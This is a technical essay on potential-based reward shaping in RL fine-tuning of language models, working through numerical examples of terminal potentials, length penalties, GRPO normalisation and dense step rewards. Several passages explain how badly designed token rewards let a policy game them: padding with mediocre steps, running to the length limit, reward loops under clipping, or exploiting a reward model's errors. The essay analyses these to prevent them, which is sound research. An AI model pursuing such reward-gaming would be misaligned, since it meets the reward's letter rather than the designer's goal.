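RED's rewards already have this form. The formula also shows how a badly scaled potential can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko work out when the last reward guides a learner correctly from the start. For a task at γ = 1 with one reward for success and a lower one for any other ending, the potential before the end must lie between these two rewards, so that the last reward is positive for success and negative for failure. They note that shaping cannot create the incentive to end well, which has to come from the original reward.

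Suppose most prefixes have potentials near 3, while finished responses score between 1 and 2. A stop token after one of these prefixes then earns roughly −2 to −1, even if the response is good. The best policy is unchanged, but until the value network learns to predict this penalty, the policy being trained may drift towards responses that run to the length limit.

Subtracting 2 from the potential of every prefix, including the prompt, would fix this. At γ = 1, the shift adds 2 to the last reward of every response and changes nothing else. Müller and Kudenko propose a similar shift for discounted tasks, leaving the terminal potential at zero. They warn that the shift can give every ending a large bonus, which draws the learner towards ending the episode anywhere, or a large penalty, which keeps it from ending the episode at all.

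### When the length limit ends the response

Many training programs penalise responses that reach the length limit without a stop token. Suppose the penalty is −1 and replaces the reward model's score. The prompt has a potential of 0, and the prefix before the last token has a potential of 3.0. The tokens up to that point have earned 3.0 in total, so the last reward must be

−1 − 3.0 = −4.

The response then returns −1, as it does under the sparse reward.

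If the program sets the last token's reward to −1, the response's total reward is 2.0, which is 3.0 too high. A response that hits the length limit then gets more reward than one that finishes with a score of 1.5, so the program favors the long responses that the penalty was meant to discourage. With a KL penalty at β = 0.5, the extra 3.0 multiplies the odds of the cut-off response relative to a correctly rewarded one by exp(3.0 / 0.5), or about 400. This mistake is easy to make because one part of a program may compute the shaped rewards and another may later overwrite the last one with the penalty.

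Deducting the penalty from the score avoids the problem. Suppose the reward model gives the cut-off text 2.6, so the sparse reward is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6. RED's usual last reward would be 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4. Subtracting the penalty makes it −1.4, and the total is 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6, which equals the sparse reward. The program doesn't have to handle the potential separately, because the usual last reward already subtracts it.

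SCAR and the other splits that rely on equal totals have no terminal potential to subtract, but an over-length penalty can still make their totals differ from the sparse reward. The Shapley values for the cut-off text add up to 2.6. If the penalty deducts 1 from the score, subtracting 1 from the last token's reward under both the split and the sparse scheme keeps the totals equal. If a reward of −1 replaces the score, the split must also total −1, so its last token's reward must fall by 3.6.

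### When the length limit only interrupts the response

A length limit may be just a convenience of training that won't apply when people use the model. The program can then treat a cut-off response as unfinished and add the value network's estimate of the remaining return. In this case, the potential at the cut-off must not be zero.

Let s_n be the prefix at the cut-off and V(s_n) the expected return from there under the original rewards. A value network trained on shaped rewards learns V(s_n) − Φ(s_n) instead, as the section on the theorem derived. At γ = 1, the bonuses and the estimate together come to

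[Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)] + [V(s_n) − Φ(s_n)] = V(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

The potential at the cut-off cancels. Setting it to zero in the first bracket would leave −Φ(s_n) in the total, so the response's potential would be subtracted twice.

For example, suppose that Φ(s_n) is 3.0, the prompt has a potential of 0, and the response would score 3.4 on average if the model could finish it. The correct total is therefore 3.4. A network trained on the shaped rewards predicts 0.4, and one trained on the original rewards predicts 3.4.

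| Φ at the cut-off | Estimate added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.4 (shaped rewards) | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 (shaped rewards) | 0.4 |
| 0 | 3.4 (original rewards) | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 3.4 (original rewards) | 6.4 |

The second row undervalues every interrupted response by 3.0, so the policy would learn to finish early. The fourth row counts the expected score almost twice, which would have the opposite effect.

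Müller and Kudenko state that the potential must also be zero when a program cuts off an episode after a fixed number of steps. This is correct if the program counts no rewards after the cut-off, but not if it adds an estimate of the shaped rewards still to come.

### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, the model produces a stop token at the end of each turn, but only the last one ends the task. Setting the potential to zero at every stop token would therefore penalise progress.

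*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* avoids this because its potential is zero only at the start and end of the whole conversation. Its agents talk to a partner to settle everyday matters, such as who will present to a client, then each side records the agreed plan. The final score is 0.8 if the plan works for both sides, plus 0.2 if the conversation supports the plan.

After each turn, the agent is asked which plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a workable plan gives a potential of 0.25. Each scenario has a second version in which one private fact differs, so that no plan works in both. Once the agent could know that fact, the potential rises by another 0.10 if its plan works and the plan from the other version's conversation would not.

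In the paper's numerical example, a conversation scores 1 and has potentials of 0.25 and 0.35 after its first two turns. Shaping changes its rewards from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. If the program set the potential to zero at the end of each turn but started the next turn from the true potential, the rewards would be 0, −0.25 and 0.65. They would total only 0.40, because both intermediate potentials would be subtracted but never added. An equally successful conversation whose potential stayed at zero because it had no workable plan until the last turn would keep the full 1.

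The potential here can vary even for the same conversation so far, because the agent's tentative plan is sampled at random and the extra 0.10 depends on a separate conversation. But neither depends on the agent's later turns. Like the noise that Li and colleagues added to RED's rewards, this variation cancels in the total and doesn't bias the reward-to-go.

The method succeeded on 28.3 percent of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0 percent for PPO with the whole score on the last turn. The difference is eight tasks, from one training run per method. When the researchers shuffled the credit among the turns, success was 26.25 percent, so they have only weak evidence that the timing of the credit matters.

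### A thinking score that stays in the total

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also cite the 1999 theorem, but their potential does not return to zero. They train a reward model, called TRM, to judge how well a language model reasons before it answers. It learns from pairs of reasoning texts that both lead to correct answers, so its score is meant to reflect clarity and efficiency instead of correctness. During reinforcement learning, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

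1 − α + α × thinking score,

where the thinking score lies between 0 and 1 and α is 0.2. Correct answers therefore earn between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues claim that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as the plain check, which pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Their proof defines the potential of a prefix as its thinking score if the final answer is correct, and as zero otherwise. They take the prompt's thinking score to be zero and add up the differences over the response, which leaves the thinking score of the finished response, discounted by γ^T for a response of T tokens. They then repeat the Bellman-equation argument from the 1999 theorem and conclude that the optimal policies are the same.

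The sum contradicts the conclusion because it is the term γⁿΦ(s_n) that Grzes identified, which differs between responses. The Bellman argument fails at the last token. For a finished response with a thinking score of 0.9, it gives a remaining value of −0.2 × 0.9 = −0.18, as if a later step would subtract the potential. No reward follows a finished response, so its remaining value is zero. The potential also depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct, so the same prefix can have two potentials, as in the proof for ABC.

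Setting the terminal potential to zero, as the social-agent paper does, would fix the last step of the proof but make TRM useless here. Zhang and colleagues train with GRPO, which compares the total rewards of several responses to the same prompt. With a zero terminal potential, the thinking scores would drop out of those totals and could not affect training.

Part of the claim is true for a simpler reason. No thinking score can raise a wrong answer's reward above a correct one's, because 0.8 is more than 0. If every prompt has a correct response and there is no KL penalty, a policy that is optimal for the new reward always answers correctly, so it is also optimal for the plain check. But a policy that is optimal for the plain check may not be optimal for the new reward. If two correct solutions have thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the plain check gives both a reward of 1, but they get 0.98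 and 0.90 under the new reward, so only the first is optimal.

Among suboptimal policies, the new reward can rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. A policy that is right 95 percent of the time with thinking scores of 0.5 earns 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 on average, while one that is right 92 percent of the time with thinking scores of 0.9 earns 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.902. Potential-based shaping with a proper terminal potential could not reverse the order of these two policies.

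Zhang and colleagues' training objective also includes a KL penalty. Under the plain check, the optimal policy would keep the two correct solutions in the same proportion as the reference model does. With the new reward and β = 0.05, it would multiply the odds of the better-reasoned solution by exp(0.08 / 0.05), or about 5.

The method's stated purpose is to favour better reasoning among correct answers, so the thinking score is part of the goal, not a neutral aid to learning. Changing the goal did not reduce accuracy in the experiments. Compared with training on the plain check alone, TRM raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 27.9 to 31.8 percent on science and general reasoning, and from 20.4 to 24.2 percent on mathematics.

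## Token rewards outside the guarantee

Token rewards that add different totals to different responses train the policy towards a different goal. Adding up the rewards over a whole response usually shows what that goal is, as it did for the thinking score in the previous section.

### Step scores paid as bonuses

Some reward models score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem, not only the answer. Suppose a training program adds each step's score, between 0 and 1, to a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct solution has four steps, which score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A wrong solution has twelve steps, which each score 0.5.

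| Payment | Short correct solution | Long wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Final reward + every step score | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Final reward + changes in step score | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| The same, minus the last step score at the end | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the bonuses add up to the average step score times the number of steps. A policy can earn another 0.5 by writing one more mediocre step, and the wrong solution earns more reward because it has more of these steps. Dividing the bonuses by the number of steps would remove this incentive, but a policy could then raise its average by padding a weak solution with easy steps that score well.

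Rewarding each step by the change in step score removes the reward for length, because the changes add up to the last step's score regardless of the number of steps. The last score still differs between solutions, so these rewards still change the goal unless the program subtracts that score at the end. A terminal potential of zero requires this subtraction.

Wang and colleagues, whose warning about step bonuses came up in the section on discounting, also argue, but do not show experimentally, that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episode is best.

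The closest experiment with a language model is in *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. During training, the model must answer immediately at two points, once before it uses the tool and once after it has reasoned about the result. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers compared rewarding the model with the difference between the two scores and rewarding it with their sum.

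| Answer before the tool | Answer after the tool | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 0 | 2 |
| right | right | 2 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0 | −2 |
| wrong | wrong | −2 | 0 |

The sum gives the highest reward when the model already has the right answer before it looks more closely, and a tool call that corrects a wrong answer receives no reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5 percent with the sum and 72.0 percent with the difference. The sum also produced the longest responses, while responses under the difference shrank from about 720 tokens to 640. Feng and colleagues conclude that under the sum the model learned to write its answer early so that it could copy it at both interruptions.

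Every response has only two of these scores, so the experiment cannot show that step bonuses lead to more steps. It does suggest that basing the reward on a score's level, instead of its change, rewards something other than progress. The comparison gives one figure per variant and no spread across training runs.

### Clipping and centring

Training programs often subtract a mean from rewards or limit extreme ones to keep updates steady. Subtracting the same constant from every response's score is harmless, but subtracting a constant from each token's reward after the score has been split among tokens penalizes longer responses more.

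Take the two responses from the section on discounting, one with 50 tokens and a score of 4, the other with 200 tokens and a score of 8. Any split that preserves the totals gives the 250 tokens 12 points between them, or 0.048 each on average. If the program subtracts this mean from every token, the totals become

4 − 50 × 0.048 = 1.6 and 8 − 200 × 0.048 = −1.6.

The worse response now has the higher total. The policy's total reward is the score minus a penalty of 0.048 per token, and the penalty changes with every batch. If the scores were −6 and −2, which represent the same preference, the mean would be −0.032. Subtracting it would add 0.032 to the reward for every token, and the totals would be −4.4 and 4.4.

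Under a KL penalty, even a small mean token reward can strongly affect response length. If the mean is −0.01 per token, ten extra tokens lower the total reward by 0.1, which at β = 0.05 divides the odds of the longer response by about 7.4.

Subtracting each response's mean token reward from its token rewards is even worse, because every response's total reward becomes zero. All policies then have the same expected return before the KL penalty, and with the penalty the optimal policy is the reference model.

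Whether centring is safe depends on the order of operations. If the program first adds up the rewards-to-go and then subtracts a common mean once from each token's credit, the mean acts as a baseline and the amount subtracted does not grow with length.

Clipping also changes the totals. Suppose each token's reward is the change in prefix score, clipped to between −1 and 1. A response whose score jumps from 0 to 3 on one token receives a total of 1, while a response whose score rises from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5 receives 2. Clipping therefore rewards gradual improvement, and a worse response can receive a higher total than a better one.

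Clipping can bring back the kind of reward loop that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. If three tokens each raise the prefix score by 0.8 and a fourth lowers it by 2.4, the score returns to its starting value. But the clipped rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and −1, which add up to 1.4, and the policy can repeat the sequence until it reaches the length limit.

Adding whatever clipping removed to the last token's reward, and leaving that reward unclipped, restores the guarantee. The token rewards then have the right total, and they are still causal because the prefix determines all the earlier rewards and so the amount added at the end. The theorem therefore covers them.

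### Log-probability ratios

A language model trained directly on human comparisons can provide token rewards without a separate reward model. Each token's reward is β log(π_p / π_ref), where π_p is the token's probability under this model and π_ref is its probability under the reference model. The reward is positive for tokens that preference training made more likely.

As the section on the theorem showed, the theorem covers these rewards if π_p is exactly the optimal policy π* for the reward model's score under a KL penalty. Over a whole response they then add up to

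β log[π*(response) / π_ref(response)] = score − β log Z,

where Z depends only on the prompt.

A real model only approximates the optimum. Write π_p(response) = π*(response) × e(response), where e is the factor by which the model gets that response's probability wrong. The sum is then

score − β log Z + β log e(response).

The last term varies between responses, so the policy also earns rewards for the other model's errors. If each token of a 200-token response is 1 percent more likely than it should be, e is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3. Errors in Li and colleagues' intermediate scores cancel in the total, but here every token's error remains.

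If the KL penalty uses the same β, the optimal policy under these rewards is π_p itself, including its errors. A weaker penalty amplifies those errors. If π_p makes a flawed response twice as likely as it should be relative to the others, reducing the penalty coefficient to β/5 raises that factor from 2 to 2⁵ = 32.

Every model is the exact optimum for some implied score, namely β log(π_p / π_ref), and the total token reward always preserves the ranking by that score. Whether this ranking agrees with the reward model's, or with people's, depends on how well preference training worked.

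The ratio must also come from a fixed model. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with the policy itself in the numerator. This rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the KL penalty with its sign reversed. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 26 percentage points, from about 25 percent to almost zero. The program also rescaled the rewards, and Singh and colleagues note that their version differs from methods that train a separate reward model. The runs show the danger of a numerator that changes during training, but they don't measure the harm from an imperfect π_p.

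### Potentials that change during training

*Length Value Model* states that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, write that the guarantee still holds, citing Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem. The two statements are compatible because the original 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, while the 2012 theorem allows a changing one if the program pairs the values correctly.

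Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, spells out the pairing. If Φ_k is the potential in use at step k, the bonus is

γΦ_{k+1}(next state) − Φ_k(current state).

The program therefore adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same number on departure, even if it revises the potential in between. The table shows the sum of the bonuses when γ = 1 and the terminal potential is zero.

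| How the program uses the potentials | Sum of the bonuses |
|---|---|
| One version for the whole response | −Φ(prompt) |
| Revised mid-response, with the pairing above | −Φ₀(prompt) |
| Old version for the current prefix, new version for the next | −Φ_old(prompt) + the sum of (Φ_new − Φ_old) over all prefixes in between |
| All bonuses recomputed with the new version | −Φ_new(prompt) |

Only the third row depends on the response. If the new version were higher by 0.01 at every prefix, the mismatch alone would reward longer responses. A 50-token response passes through 49 prefixes between the prompt and the end, so it would gain 0.49, while a 200-token response would gain 1.99.

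The risk arises mainly for algorithms that store old experience and reuse it. Müller and Kudenko use such an algorithm to train simulated robots. A small vision-language model labels which of two images is closer to the goal, and a network learns the potential from those labels. Whenever the network changes, the program recomputes all the stored shaping rewards (last row of the table).

RLHF usually fits the first row. The program samples a batch of responses, scores them all with the same version of the potential, and may revise the potential before the next batch. Within a batch, shaping lowers the total reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so the shaped task has the same optimal policy as the original.

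Bahrpeyma cautions that if a potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the guarantee holds for an enlarged process whose state includes those parameters, but not necessarily for the original task. Fixing the potential before sampling each batch avoids this problem, because the amount subtracted can no longer depend on the tokens.

The theorem also does not establish that a learner can keep up as the program sets a series of different shaped tasks. If a prefix's potential rises by 0.5, the correct estimate of the remaining shaped return falls by 0.5, and the value network is wrong by that amount until it adjusts.

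Shaped returns also cannot be compared across batches. If the prompt's potential tracks the policy's average score, the average shaped return stays at zero however much the policy improves, so progress is visible only in the original scores.

### GRPO and its normalisation

GRPO, the algorithm that trained the policy with thinking scores in the previous section, is short for group-relative policy optimisation. It gives every token in a response the credit

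(response's reward − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1, and the others are wrong, with rewards of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Tokens in correct responses get a credit of about 1.7 and tokens in wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every credit is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

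A potential-based bonus with a terminal potential of zero cancels out when GRPO compares the total rewards of responses to the same prompt, so it cannot affect training. Token rewards can help GRPO only if tokens in the same response receive different credits, and then two sets of token rewards with the same total can produce different updates.

For example, a two-token response might score 1, with potentials of 0 at the prompt and 0.8 after the first token. The sparse rewards are 0 and 1, so both tokens have a reward-to-go of 1. The shaped rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, which also total 1, but the rewards-to-go are 1 and 0.2. No single weight on the whole response could reproduce both values. Singh and colleagues note more generally that the gradient of potential-based shaping on a sampled batch need not equal any reweighting of whole responses.

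The 0.8 subtracted from the second token is a baseline, and its effect averages out over many choices at the same prefix. It does not cancel within one batch, because most prefixes occur only once in a group of eight long responses. Normalisation can also prevent it from cancelling on average. Subtracting the group's mean token reward from each token before adding up the rewards-to-go repeats the centring mistake and makes the return depend on response length.

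*TACO* normalises its tool reward separately from the reward for the final answer, which discards the size of the difference. In a group of eight, a response with a difference of 2 gets a credit of about 2.6 if the other seven have 0, but zero if they also have 2.

Feng and colleagues include a proof of the 1999 theorem and observe that their tool reward has the form of a potential difference. But they call the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the program normalises the reward over a group and the on-the-spot answers only approximate a state's value.

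That caution is necessary even without normalisation. The shaping theorem requires a terminal potential of zero and a bonus at every step. *TACO* rewards only the change from before the tool call to after it, leaving out the change from the prompt to the first interruption and the subtraction at the end. Two responses with the same right answer can therefore receive different totals, 2 if the earlier answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. In principle, a policy could get a higher total by staying vague until it has used the tool. *TACO* reports no sign of this in its experiments, and the tool reward's weight of 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, limits the incentive.

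### Do dense rewards help GRPO?

Singh and colleagues tested whether such rewards are worth the extra compute, in 1,668 training runs on six small models. To calculate their main dense reward, they cut a solution into six segments and sample up to four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate. This change estimates the advantage of the segment's tokens, so adding it to GRPO's credit should push the policy in roughly the right direction.

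The table gives the accuracy of this method minus that of plain GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics.

| What the two methods had in common | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Number of generated tokens | −14.3 |

The continuations made up 91 percent of all generated tokens, so plain GRPO made 584 updates with the number of tokens that the dense reward used for 50. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed the gap at equal tokens to 6.8 points. In a further test, none of four variants of the dense reward outperformed plain GRPO when given the same training time.

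Splits such as RED avoid this overhead because they need no extra text. A learned critic that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal state is a closer comparison. At equal tokens, using the critic as a baseline gained 0.7 points, while using the changes in its predictions as rewards made no clear difference (−0.4). At equal training time, both versions did worse than plain GRPO because fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time.

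The responses in the main runs had at most 380 tokens, and uniform credit does least harm when responses are short. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a reward of this kind outperformed GRPO in earlier work with a different training recipe.

A separate experiment varied the weight on the dense reward over 32 updates. With weights of 1 or less, accuracy stayed within 3 points of plain GRPO. With a weight of 5, it ended 12.4 points lower, although the direction of the dense reward's gradient still almost exactly matched an independent estimate of the best direction. The policy had become much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting point was about 30 times as large as with low weights. At a weight of 4, shuffling the credits among a response's tokens lowered accuracy by 7.4 points less than leaving them on the correct tokens, over five paired runs.

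Under the theorem, multiplying a potential by five still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee does not apply here, because the program centred and rescaled the credits within each response and used them directly instead of summing them into rewards-to-go.

### Changing the goal on purpose

Invariance is undesirable when a designer wants to reward sound reasoning as well as correct answers. Suppose a solution reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. An automatic check of the answer gives it a reward of 1, the same as a sound solution. A step scorer could detect both errors, but if its scores serve only as a potential, their contributions sum to zero over the whole solution, and both solutions still get the same total reward. To favor the sound solution, the designer has to let the step scores change that total.

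The length reward in *Length Value Model*, described in the section on discounting, can be a deliberate change of this kind. The paper proposes separate value estimates for the task and for length, so that a designer can change the weight on length without redefining what either network predicts. It also reports results for ART, a model trained with a length penalty. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, ART's responses averaged 5,599 tokens, down from 6,595 for the model it started from, and accuracy fell from 60 percent to 51.25 percent. Only some users would accept that trade, and a designer could not use a potential-based reward to specify it.

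The argument against such changes is that the step signal may be wrong. Müller and Kudenko point out that a reward model used directly must closely match the true task, whereas errors in a potential only slow learning, so they can use a small, inaccurate vision-language model. A designer should therefore add a signal to the total reward only if it detects something the final score misses, and does so reliably enough that the policy can't gain much by exploiting its errors.

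The form of the addition matters too. One could reuse TRM's formula from the previous section but replace the thinking score with the lowest step score, so that a correct answer earns 0.8 plus 0.2 times that score. The solution with the cancelling errors would receive 0.86 if its worst step scored 0.3, and a sound solution would receive 0.98 if its worst step scored 0.9. Extra steps cannot raise the lowest score. A split that preserves this total would not change the goal any further.
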